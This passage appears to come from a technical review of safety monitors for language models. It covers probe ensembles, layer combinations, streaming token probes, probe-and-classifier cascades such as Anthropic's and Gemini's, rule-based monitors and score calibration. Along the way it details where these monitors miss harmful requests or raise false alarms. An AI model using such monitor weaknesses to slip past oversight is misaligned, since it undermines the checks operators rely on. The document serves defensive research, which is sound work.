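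Averaging and voting cannot remove a shared topic effect because a higher score from any probe can only make a flag more likely. A learned combination can also give a probe a negative weight. In the two-number example, the original probe scores requests by $3 \times \text{topic} + 2 \times \text{action}$. If a second probe measures only topic, subtracting three times its score leaves $2 \times \text{action}$, which classifies all four requests correctly. But the combination needs hard negatives in its training data to learn that negative weight. In AdvBench and Alpaca alone, topic still predicts the label, so training on them would not lead the combination to subtract it.

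### Why new random seeds should help little

The cheapest way to build an ensemble is to train the same probe several times from different random starting points, called seeds. There is a simple argument that this should do little for benign requests on dangerous topics:

1. Averaging and voting do not remove an error that all the probes share.
2. Probes trained on the same broad contrast, such as AdvBench against Alpaca, mostly share the topic error.
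3. Changing the seed does not change that contrast.
4. An ensemble of probes that differ only in their seeds should therefore make about as many of these false alarms as one of its members.

Averaging and voting necessarily preserve the errors that probes share. It is less certain that probes trained on the same contrast share the topic error, but two things suggest that they do. Topic helps to separate the training classes, so almost any fitting method will use it. All three types of probe that Wang and colleagues tried also misjudged most of their cleaned prompts. These results show that the methods fail on the same kind of input, but not how often they fail on the same prompts.

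For some probes, the random seed makes no difference. A mean-difference probe involves no randomness once the examples are fixed. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which training should find from any starting point. Only neural networks and other methods with many possible solutions give noticeably different probes when the seed changes.

For each of the five models, Schwarz trained three small neural networks on AdvBench and Alpaca with different seeds and averaged their standardised scores. This ensemble's AUROC on the 70 matched pairs was at most 0.876, and a single logistic probe trained on the same data did better for every model. Averaging did not solve the problem, but the published scores are only for the ensemble, so they do not show how much it helped.

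Fitting the probes with different methods makes them more varied, but it may not help either. On the Llama model, the mean-difference probe caught all 70 harmful requests and flagged 69 of the 70 benign ones, while the logistic probe caught 37 and flagged 5. If the ensemble flags a request only when both probes do, it catches the same 37 harmful requests as the logistic probe and flags 4 or 5 benign ones. If it flags a request when either probe does, it flags almost everything. At these thresholds, each rule performs about as well as one of the two probes alone.

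Training data that include hard negatives made a larger difference. The classifiers that Schwarz trained on the 70 matched pairs and applied to two further cohorts were ensembles. Cross-validation produced five models of each type, each trained on roughly four fifths of the pairs. Schwarz standardised and averaged their scores, and for the neural networks also averaged over three seeds. The AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on those cohorts are therefore for the averaged scores, not for single classifiers.

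These results do not establish that averaging helped, because they include no comparison with one of the five models alone or with a single model trained on all 70 pairs. The five models also shared most of their training data, so their errors were probably highly correlated. For logistic regression, the averaged model is itself a single linear probe. The matched training labels are the more likely cause of the high AUROCs, since the five-model average did far better than the three-seed average trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

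### Combining probes from different layers

Probes on different layers are more likely to disagree, because a model's representation of a request changes with depth. In Balani and Panda's tests, for example, the best layer for hard negatives was much deeper than the best one for easy negatives. An ensemble across layers could therefore use information that a probe on one badly chosen layer would miss.

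Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) developed a learned combination of this kind in *Aggregate and conquer*. At each layer, they train a predictor on the last-token activation and extract from it one or more directions that matter for the concept being detected. Projecting the activations onto these directions gives a few numbers per layer. A final predictor learns how to weight the numbers from all layers.

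The predictor at each layer can be linear or a recursive feature machine, a nonlinear method that scores an input by its similarity to the training examples. After fitting a predictor $f$, the method computes

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^{\top},$$

where $\nabla f(x_i)$ shows how the prediction changes as each coordinate of training example $x_i$ changes. The matrix $A$ is large in directions that strongly affect the prediction. The method refits the predictor with similarities that give these directions more weight, and repeats the process several times. The main eigenvectors of the final matrix are the directions used in the ensemble.

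The researchers used F1 to compare these ensembles with the best single layer on several benchmarks. F1 is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, the effect of combining layers depended on the method. Each cell below gives F1 for the best single layer, followed by F1 for all layers combined, with the same method used at both stages.

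| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.564 → 0.720 | 0.731 → 0.746 | 0.736 → 0.759 |
| Linear regression | 0.783 → 0.798 | 0.669 → 0.825 | 0.684 → 0.725 |
| Recursive feature machine | 0.814 → 0.689 | 0.850 → 0.833 | 0.736 → 0.720 |

Combining layers helped the linear methods and hurt the nonlinear one. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of toxic content, combining layers raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.16 for every method and model. On TruthGen, which tests for untruthful answers, no F1 score changed by more than 0.014. Layer ensembles can help, but they are not reliably better than one well-chosen layer.

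Beaglehole and colleagues do not report results for hard negatives separately in their main comparisons. Readers cannot infer the ensembles' performance on hard negatives from F1, because F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number and depends on the proportion of harmful inputs in the test set. If all the negatives used to train the final predictor are easy, it may give the most weight to early layers that separate inputs by topic and style, even when later layers would work better on hard negatives.

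*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector that combines layers. It uses linear probes to find neurons that are informative about harm, then learns how much weight to give each layer. The researchers report that SIREN substantially outperformed open-source guard models (separately trained safety classifiers) with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. The comparison is with detectors that use only the last layer of another model, so several differences could explain the gain. The headline results cover whole benchmarks and do not show whether SIREN flags fewer hard negatives.

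### Several boundaries at one layer

An ensemble can also place several linear boundaries in the activations of one layer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a September study mainly about using probes to train models, includes a detector of this type. It computes

$$z_k(h) = w_k \cdot \phi(h) + b_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

for each token's activation $h$, where $\phi$ either leaves the activation unchanged or converts it into nonlinear features. The detector flags a token if any of the $K$ scores is positive. To count as benign, a token must satisfy every constraint $z_k(h) \le 0$.

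Adding independently trained probes under an "any may fire" rule would raise the FPR, as in the table above. This detector fits its boundaries together to avoid this. During training, tokens from benign replies must satisfy all the constraints, while each token from a harmful reply need only violate the one assigned to it. Different boundaries can therefore specialise in different kinds of harm.

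Several boundaries can solve some problems that no single linear probe can. In an earlier example, harmful requests lay at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and benign ones at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). Let $v$ be the first coordinate plus three times the second. Both benign points have $v = 0$, while the harmful ones have $v = 6$ and $v = -6$. Boundaries at $v = 3$ and $v = -3$ therefore classify all four points correctly, with the benign ones between them. But training only teaches the probes to keep the kinds of benign input in the training data between the boundaries. If those are all everyday requests, a benign request on a dangerous topic can easily fall outside.

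The study used 750 harmful and 750 benign replies to fit the detector. On the original models, a version with 16 boundaries and nonlinear features separated harmful from benign activations about as well as a single linear probe. The main experiments did not test hard negatives separately, so the advantage of extra boundaries for reducing false alarms is still theoretical. Schwarz's matched pairs show no sign of it, since curved classifiers did no better on them than logistic regression.

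### Combining token scores within one conversation

A probe that monitors a conversation as it unfolds also has to combine many scores, one for each token. If the highest score decides, the rule is "any may fire", and a single technical term can trigger a false alarm. He and colleagues designed SC-TopK to make the decision depend on more of the conversation. Their probe concatenates the activations from all layers at token $t$ and computes a linear score $z_t$. It then averages the 16 most recent scores:

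$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

During training, the score of the whole conversation is the average of its $K$ highest windows. With $\mathcal{T}_K$ for the positions of these windows,

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar z_t .$$

The researchers used $K = 8$. They also penalised uneven scores in benign conversations. Each window gets a weight $p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t / 2)$, so high-scoring windows count more, and the penalty is the weighted variance

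$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t (\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_t p_t \bar z_t}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

If $y$ is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a benign one, the training loss is

$$\ell\big(y, \sigma(z_{\text{seq}})\big) + 0.01\,(1-y)\,V,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. When the probe is running, it no longer averages the top windows, because later ones do not exist yet. It uses a running average instead, $\hat z_t = 0.1\,\bar z_t + 0.9\,\hat z_{t-1}$, which rises slowly unless high scores continue.

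Suppose a benign conversation has 90 windows that score −4 and 10 that score 2. The variance $V$ is about 8.7, which adds 0.09 to the loss. The cross-entropy is much larger, at 2.13, so the penalty only weakly discourages isolated peaks. The penalty is also zero when every window has the same score, even if that score is high.

Averaging the top eight windows is meant to require high scores in several places, but the formula does not guarantee this. The windows overlap, so one token belongs to 16 of them. If one token scores 32 and all the others score 0, each of these 16 windows averages 2. The average of the top eight is then 2, the same as the highest single window average.

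The change may also help because it trains the probe directly on the passages most likely to cause a false alarm. SC-TopK puts the whole cross-entropy loss on the eight highest-scoring windows, whereas SWiM, the earlier streaming method it modifies, spreads the loss over all windows in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. Under SWiM, in a benign conversation of 3,000 tokens, about the average length in the weapons-related data, 16 windows receive only 4% of the weight if they score 2 points above the rest, and 44% if they score 5 points above.

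He et al. report that SC-TopK raised TPR at 1% FPR on biological misuse by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines. This figure is probably in percentage points, though the abstract's wording could also mean a relative increase. The paper gives the underlying TPRs only in a chart, but it reports the accompanying 16.80% gain in the same way, and that gain is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35%. AUROC rose by less than one point, from 97.40% to 98.21%, another case where it barely reflected a large improvement at a low FPR.

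The 16.80-point gain is in log-space AUROC, which measures the TPR at FPRs between 0.1% and 10% and gives each tenfold range of FPR equal weight. On Llama 3.1 8B, using the top eight windows accounted for 13.5 points of the gain, and the variance penalty accounted for the other 3.3. These figures are averages over two test sets. One contains benign conversations from general chatbot use, and the other, Bio-Conv, contains harmful and benign conversations about biology.

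SC-TopK helped most on Bio-Conv, where the benign conversations are closer to the harmful ones. On Qwen3-8B, its log-space AUROC was 94.1% with general benign conversations, compared with 86.7% for SWiM. On Bio-Conv it was 66.9%, compared with about 35% for SWiM, calculated from the published averages. SC-TopK beat the next-best probe on Bio-Conv by about 14 points, but on Gemma 2 9B its lead was less than one point.

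The gains on chemical weapons were much smaller. Averaged over seven sets of benign inputs, SC-TopK's log-space AUROC was 1.7 to 2.8 points higher than SWiM's, depending on the model. For Llama, the 2.8-point gain was about as large as the variation between training runs. Applying the probe to the output of the model's feed-forward (MLP) blocks instead of the residual stream (the running total that passes between layers) had a bigger effect, adding 6.6 to 12 points.

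Chemical vocabulary remained a problem even with SC-TopK. With the same harmful requests, the Llama probe's log-space AUROC was 87.6% against random benign chatbot queries about other subjects and 68.0% against benign chemistry queries. The gaps for the other two models were 12 and 17 points. These gaps occurred even though the training data included harmless questions on topics related to the harmful ones.

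In an appendix, He et al. tested sensitivity to keywords more directly. They had a language model place about 64 terms associated with biological weapons in 12 kinds of harmless request, such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt looked, and the researchers kept the 448 that it rated clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this set than on the main biological tests. SC-TopK ranked second on both Llama and Qwen, beating SWiM by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. The AUROC of a language model fine-tuned as a classifier fell by a comparable amount, so the problem is not specific to probes.

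These prompts are hard negatives in that they share vocabulary with harmful ones, but few would resemble a scientist's technical question. The filter also removed any that looked even slightly suspicious. AUROC does not show how many of these prompts a deployed probe would flag, and the appendix gives no FPR at a fixed threshold.

Some examples are consistent with the intended effect. SWiM flagged a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for a fictional disease, while SC-TopK did not. But most probes, including SC-TopK, flagged requests from *Plague Inc.* players for advice on spreading a virus within the game. The researchers also found that SC-TopK still gets worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms, because many windows have high scores for the same wrong reason and averaging them does not remove the error.

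## Adding detectors that use different evidence

Technical vocabulary can raise a probe's scores throughout a benign conversation, and a second probe trained on the same data will usually make the same mistake. A detector that uses different evidence may avoid it, and this could be a separate language model that reads the text or a group of probes for different parts of a harmful act. An operator can also add a question to the prompt, which changes what the activations represent.

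### How much a different detector adds

A weaker detector can be a better addition than a second copy of a good one. Suppose the scores of two detectors follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, both among harmful requests and among hard negatives. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the gaps between each detector's average scores for the two groups, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the detectors' scores among requests with the same label. The best weighted sum of the two scores then separates the groups by

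$$d = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2 + d_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

standard deviations. The table applies this to a probe with a gap of 1.5 and two possible additions.

| Detectors | Gap | Harmful requests caught at 5% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe alone | 1.5 | 44% |
| Probe and near-copy ($d_2 = 1.5$, $\rho = 0.9$) | 1.54 | 46% |
| Probe and text classifier ($d_2 = 1.2$, $\rho = 0.2$) | 1.76 | 55% |

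The text classifier would catch only 33% on its own, but it adds far more than the near-copy because its errors are mostly different from the probe's. The best weights are about 58% for the probe and 42% for the text classifier, but the exact weights hardly matter in this case, since a plain average still has a gap of 1.74.

To measure $\rho$, a developer has to compare the detectors' scores on requests that share a label. Any two useful detectors give higher scores to harmful requests, so their scores correlate across a mixed test set even if their errors are unrelated. If $\rho$ were 0 for the probe and the text classifier above, their scores would still have a correlation of 0.31 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful requests and hard negatives.

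Developers can also measure the overlap between decisions. If two detectors flag shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the hard negatives, and both flag a share $b$, the correlation between their false alarms is

$$\phi = \frac{b - f_1 f_2}{\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}} .$$

Suppose two detectors each flag 300 of the same 1,000 hard negatives. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 90 false alarms, and $\phi$ would be 0. If they share 240, $\phi$ is 0.71, and requiring both to fire removes only 60 of the first detector's 300 false alarms. Whether the detectors miss the same harmful requests needs a separate calculation, because a pair can share most of its false alarms and still have very different misses.

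### Combining a probe with a text classifier

The most detailed test of such a pair is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which combined a probe with language models fine-tuned to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe is the SWiM probe that He and colleagues later modified, and it uses activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The main text classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and it judges each reply together with the request that led to it.

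The ensemble takes a weighted average of the two logits, which are the scores before the function $\sigma$ converts them to probabilities:

$$z_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha z_{\text{probe}} + (1 - \alpha) z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

The researchers tested the probe and the Haiku classifier, separately and together, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. To make the comparison fair, they set each system's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attempts, nearly matching the Haiku classifier. The two together missed substantially fewer than either alone. Pairing the Haiku classifier with another text classifier, about a third of its size, improved results only modestly.

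Cunningham and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each pair on the test set itself, which inflates the scores of all the ensembles. This probably had little effect on the main result, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

To explain the result, they computed the Spearman correlation between detectors, which measures how similarly two detectors rank the same exchanges. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers. This fits the idea that activations provide evidence a text classifier does not use, although the probe and the classifiers learned from the same exchanges. The probe's labels came from another, larger text classifier, so its mistakes could have carried over to the probe.

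The correlation analysis covers only attempts to obtain harmful information, so it provides little evidence on whether the detectors share false alarms. In the one result on hard negatives, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many the ensemble flagged, so averaging could have removed many of the probe's extra false alarms or left the ensemble worse than the text classifier alone.

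McKenzie and colleagues also found that probes and language models make partly different errors. They averaged the score of a probe that detects high-stakes conversations with the score of a second model. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, raised the AUROC even though that model alone did worse than the probe. But when they prompted the same model instead of fine-tuning it, the combination did much worse than the probe alone.

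A plain average can perform worse than the probe alone when the other detector is too weak. In the statistical model above, averaging the probe with a detector that guesses at random cuts the gap between the classes from 1.5 to 1.06, and the share of harmful requests caught at 5% FPR falls from 44% to 28%. Adding a detector that makes different errors is useful only if it also separates the classes reasonably well, or if the combination learns to give it little weight.

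In hand-written tests, McKenzie and colleagues found the kind of mistake that a second detector might correct. Their probe flagged a question from someone who had used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was wrong. When they deleted the word "emergency", the probe classified the question as low-stakes. This is a cleaner test for trigger words than most because only one word changed. However, it is a single example, and they do not report whether the language models classified it correctly.

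The probe made the opposite mistake when a dangerous request contained reassuring words. It could miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", and humour sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes prompt. To correct these errors, a second detector would have to raise the score, which it can do only if the system runs it.

### Consulting the second detector only when needed

In a cascade, the probe screens every request and passes only the suspicious ones to a second language model, which makes the final decision. The system answers the rest directly. This takes less compute than running the second model on every request. Because a flag from the probe no longer means a refusal, the operator can set the probe's threshold low.

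In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. Suppose the probe catches 95 of them, flags 5% of the benign requests, and passes everything it flags to the second model, which flags 90 of the 95 harmful requests. The number of false alarms then depends on how many of the benign requests the second model also flags.

| Stage | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
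| Probe | 95 | 49,995 |
| Second model, if it flags 1% of the benign requests it receives | 90 | 500 |
| Second model, if it flags 20% of the benign requests it receives | 90 | 9,999 |

The second model can remove almost all the false alarms, but it never sees the 5 harmful requests that the probe missed. Even a perfect second model would catch only 95. In general, if it flags a share $T_2$ of the harmful requests it receives and a share $F_2$ of the benign ones,

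$$\text{TPR} = \text{TPR}_{\text{probe}} \times T_2, \qquad \text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_{\text{probe}} \times F_2 .$$

Neither rate can exceed the probe's own rate.

The last two rows differ because $F_2$ is the second model's FPR on the benign requests that the probe flags, not on all benign traffic. These are the benign requests that most resemble harmful ones, so the second model may also misclassify them. A model that flags 1% of all benign traffic might flag 20% of these requests, leaving as many false alarms as a single probe with a 1% FPR. A developer therefore has to measure the second model's errors on the requests that the probe flags.

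Anthropic's final system is a cascade of this type. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial that does not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so over 99% of the requests sent to the classifier were not flagged.

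The 0.05% is a flag rate, and an unknown share of the flags were correct. If harmful requests were very rare, most of the flags were false alarms, and the FPR was close to 0.05%. The FPR could also be much higher among chemists and biologists, since the 0.05% is an average over all traffic.

The paper compares this flag rate with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, but its own measurements show a smaller improvement. The researchers' version of the previous design flagged 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs without a probe flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final system, but had a higher rate of serious failures in adversarial testing. These failure rates are based on only one to five failures per system.

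The clearest advantage was lower computation. One intermediate design was already a cascade, but its first stage was a language model that judged every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the computation. With a probe instead, the first stage takes almost no computation. The final system used about an eighth as much computation as that intermediate design and a fortieth as much as a single classifier running on every exchange. On the collected exchanges, the cascade could catch more than the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation.

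The second stage in Anthropic's system does not overrule the probe entirely. For each exchange that it receives, the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

Suppose the system flags positive scores, and a benign chemistry question gets 4 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The final score is 0.85, so the system flags the question, although the classifier alone would have cleared it. But the probe's score can also keep a harmful exchange flagged when the classifier wrongly scores it as benign. Whether combining the scores reduces total errors on hard negatives depends on which detector is more reliable there.

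### Choosing which requests get a second opinion

A second detector that sees only high-scoring conversations can't correct the probe's misses. McKenzie and colleagues instead used a language model to score the conversations the probe was least certain about, including some it had scored slightly too low. They ranked conversations by probe score, selected a fixed percentage closest to the median, and averaged the two detectors' scores for those. They kept the probe's score for the rest.

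The cascade had a higher AUROC than either detector alone with every language model except the one that needed the most computation, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. With that model, the cascade came close to the model's own AUROC while using much less computation. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second detector, sending it 40% of the conversations gave about the same AUROC as using it alone on all of them.

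The median score works as a guide to uncertainty in these tests because half of the conversations in each dataset are high-stakes. In real traffic, where perhaps one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is an ordinary benign one, and requests that score near it would be among those that least need a second check. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this selection rule in deployment.

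They used the median because the probes were imperfectly calibrated. The probes tended to underestimate the stakes. Among conversations with the same predicted probability, the share labelled high-stakes was usually larger than predicted. Calibration was especially poor on a set of mental-health conversations and a small set of medical dialogues. Most of the language-model classifiers were also poorly calibrated. Averaging such scores can be misleading, because 0.7 from one detector may be much stronger evidence than 0.7 from the other.

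The datasets also contain few of the borderline cases that a cascade is supposed to resolve. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers discarded those it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. They report AUROC for the cascades but no false positive rate on hard negatives, so the gains may not carry over to those inputs.

More suitable training data also helped. McKenzie and colleagues raised their probes' AUROC by fine-tuning them on as few as 32 labelled conversations from the same sources as the test data. With more examples, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language-model detector in the study. A developer who can label a few hundred real conversations may therefore gain as much from retraining the probe as from adding a second model.

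### Hard negatives in the Gemini cascade

A larger model is not necessarily better at recognising hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes for cyber-attack requests with Gemini models prompted to detect such requests. The table below shows the error rates.

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Single-turn hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Short attack requests missed |
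| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attack requests, but Flash flagged about twice as many single-turn hard negatives. The test sets are small. The published percentages are consistent with 149 single-turn prompts, of which the probe flagged 10 and Flash flagged 21, and 61 multi-turn conversations.

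Training may explain the difference. The probe learned from hard negatives collected by security experts and from synthetic conversations that discuss security without becoming malicious, while the Gemini models had only the instruction. The published breakdown of the training set lists 1,928 short attack prompts and 1,206 ordinary benign ones but does not list the hard negatives separately, so their share is unclear.

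Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold on separate data that contained attacks and ordinary prompts but no hard negatives. In the overall test score, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. A rise of 10 percentage points in the FPR on one set of hard negatives therefore affects the score no more than a rise of 0.4 points on one set of ordinary prompts.

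The researchers chose these weights because ordinary prompts make up nearly all of the traffic, and because they consider it acceptable to flag hard negatives occasionally. A company whose customers are mostly security analysts would need different weights, and a different detector might then be best.

Their cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold pass, requests above the upper one are flagged, and the rest go to a Gemini model. To set the thresholds, the researchers started by sending every request to Gemini. They then gradually expanded the ranges of low and high scores handled by the probe alone, starting where this added the least error per Gemini call avoided. A hard negative that scores above the upper threshold is therefore flagged without being checked by Gemini.

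The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is tentative. The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. It passed 8% of requests to Flash according to the paper's main comparison, but about 3% according to an appendix.

The lower weighted error also does not show that the cascade flagged fewer hard negatives, because they have little weight in the score and Flash flagged more of them than the probe did. A cascade reduces these false alarms only if Flash clears more of the hard negatives it receives than the probe would have. Kramár and colleagues report only the combined error for the cascades.

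Training 100 probes of each design from different random seeds and keeping the one with the lowest error on the threshold-setting data brought a small gain. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points, with a median of 0.3. The difference between the best design and a linear probe with averaging was 3.9 points. Averaging the 100 probes instead of selecting one might have given a different result.

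### Requiring several elements at once

When scores are averaged, a very high score for one kind of evidence can make up for the absence of another. A logical rule that requires both kinds avoids this problem. In the two-number example, a benign request on a harmful topic scored 7 because its high topic coordinate outweighed its negative action coordinate. A rule that requires the topic coordinate to exceed 1.5 and the action coordinate to exceed 0 would correctly pass the benign request and still flag the typical harmful one. However, it would miss the harmful request on an everyday topic.

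*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) presents a monitor built on this principle. Its detector scores each token for 23 small elements, such as making a threat, discussing taxation or telling the user to click on something. The monitor records which elements appear in a conversation and flags the conversation only if they match one of nine rules. The rule for racist content, for example, requires the model to be creating content, the subject to be ethnic or racial identity, and the text to contain either a threat or hate speech. A question about an ethnic group's history doesn't trigger this rule because it meets only the second condition.

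To train the detector, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write short examples of each element, then asked the monitored model to revise each one while thinking about the element. They recorded activations from several layers as the model wrote. A small recurrent network learned to recognise the elements from these activations and needed no benign conversations for training.

For each of nine types of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 benign conversations on closely related subjects to serve as hard negatives. On Mistral-7B, the monitor's FPR was 2% for election propaganda and for scams that impersonate a tax authority, and rounded to zero for the other seven types. A classifier trained to recognise each type of misuse as a whole had an average FPR of 7%, with 35% for phishing. The published averages imply that both methods caught a little over 90% of the harmful conversations, so the rules' advantage was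 almost entirely in raising fewer false alarms.

Ordinary conversations were harder for the monitor than these hard negatives. Its false positive rate was 8.8% on conversations with an AI assistant (UltraChat) and 0.8% on dialogues between people (DialogueSum). A developer would have expected at most 2% for the paper's hard negatives.

One likely cause is that some rules also describe innocent behaviour. The phishing rule requires the model to be creating content and any one of telling someone to click or enter something, telling someone to provide something, or personal information. Writing a newsletter that invites readers to click a link satisfies it. Requests for such texts are common in conversations with an assistant and rare in dialogues between people, which would fit the gap between the two collections.

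The number of rules could also contribute, because matching any one of the nine triggers a flag. If each rule independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the overall FPR would be 8.6%.

The low FPRs on hard negatives may also be optimistic because the same language model wrote both the examples of the elements and the test conversations, and real users may mix the elements in less predictable ways. Rozenfeld and colleagues also found that GPT-4, when told what to look for in each category, did as well as their monitor on ordinary text, so the text contained enough information to make these distinctions. The monitor's advantage on such text was that it added less than 1% to the time needed to generate each token.

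### Adding a question before reading the activations

An operator can get different evidence from the same model by asking it about the request. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe scored the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discarded the instruction before generating the reply, so the user received the same answer as without it. The instruction is only 29 tokens long, so it adds little computation.

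The instruction could help because it asks the model to classify something or because it uses the words "malicious" and "benign". To separate these effects, David and Fomin also tested a version that offered only the meaningless classes A and B, and another that told the model to read the message carefully without mentioning classes. They trained each probe on 12 of the 13 datasets and tested it on the remaining one. The table shows the average change from a probe with no added text, in percentage points, over the nine datasets that contain malicious inputs. Both Gemma figures for the careful-reading version cover only eight of those nine.

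| Added instruction | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read carefully | AUROC | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Classify as A or B | AUROC | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | AUROC | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| Read carefully | TPR at 1% FPR | −9.1 | +17.3 | +4.7 |
| Classify as A or B | TPR at 1% FPR | −8.4 | +17.6 | +4.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | TPR at 1% FPR | +19.6 | +24.2 | +4.5 |

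On Llama and Gemma, most of the gain in AUROC came from the format, since asking for a meaningless classification helped almost as much as naming the real classes. At 1% FPR, however, naming the real classes raised the TPR by a further 28 points on Llama and 6.6 points on Gemma. On Qwen, naming them made almost no difference.

The Llama results are another example of a misleading AUROC. The A-or-B question improved AUROC but lowered the share of malicious inputs caught at 1% FPR from 31% to about 23%. With the real class names, the share rose to 51%.

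The effect of the format was less consistent than the averages suggest. Asking Llama to classify the input by its grammar raised the AUROC by 2.0 points, but asking it to classify by length lowered the AUROC by 1.6 points. The format also mattered less for probes that combine activations from many tokens, where most of the gain came from adding any text at all. Averaged over four such probes on Llama's main layer, an irrelevant sentence about the ocean raised the AUROC by 1.5 points, compared with 1.85 for the question about malicious inputs.

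These results do not show that a question reduces false alarms on hard negatives. David and Fomin measured the FPR on one shared pool of benign inputs, drawn largely from everyday chats and instructions, with no separate set of benign requests on dangerous subjects. If the activation at the end of the question mainly represents the answer the model is about to give, the probe will tend to repeat the model's mistakes, including calling benign requests malicious.

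A probe that uses the question could still be useful as a second member of an ensemble. It would need much less compute than a separate language model, and it would read different activations from the original probe. David and Fomin tested each probe by itself, so they did not measure how strongly the errors of probes with and without the question are correlated.

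## Calibrating scores and setting thresholds

The operator has to turn the score from a single probe or an ensemble into a decision. Calibration and threshold setting require little compute and no retraining of the probe, so they are an obvious response to a high false positive rate. They can correct badly scaled scores and misplaced thresholds, but they can't fix the order of the scores when a benign request scores above a harmful one.

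### Four calibration methods

Every calibration method needs labelled examples that the probe did not train on, because a probe's scores on its own training examples look more reliable than its scores on new requests.

Sigmoid scaling, also called Platt scaling, passes the score $s$ through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}} .$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy on the held-out examples. The slope $a$ controls how quickly the probability rises with the score, and $b$ shifts the score at which the probability reaches 50%.

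Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, the temperature $T$. It divides the probe's logit (the input to $\sigma$) by $T$, which the developer also chooses by minimising cross-entropy. A logit of 4 normally means 98%, but at $T = 2.9$ it means 80%. A logit of 0 means 50% at any temperature, so this method can make a probe less confident but cannot correct a probe that scores every input too high.

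Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of an input being harmful never falls as the score rises. The developer sorts the held-out examples from lowest to highest score and gives each a value of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is benign. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the procedure merges the two and replaces them with their average, repeating this until none is. For six sorted examples labelled 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the result is 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Isotonic regression needs more data than the other methods because its curve can take almost any rising shape.

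Beta calibration starts from the probe's own probability $u$ and fits three numbers in

$$p = \sigma\big(c + a \ln u - b \ln(1 - u)\big), \qquad a, b > 0 .$$

Separate values for $a$ and $b$ let the curve bend differently near 0 and near 1. If $a = b$, the method is the same as sigmoid scaling of the logit, and if $c = 0$ as well, it is the same as temperature scaling.

### Why calibrating one score leaves the ranking unchanged

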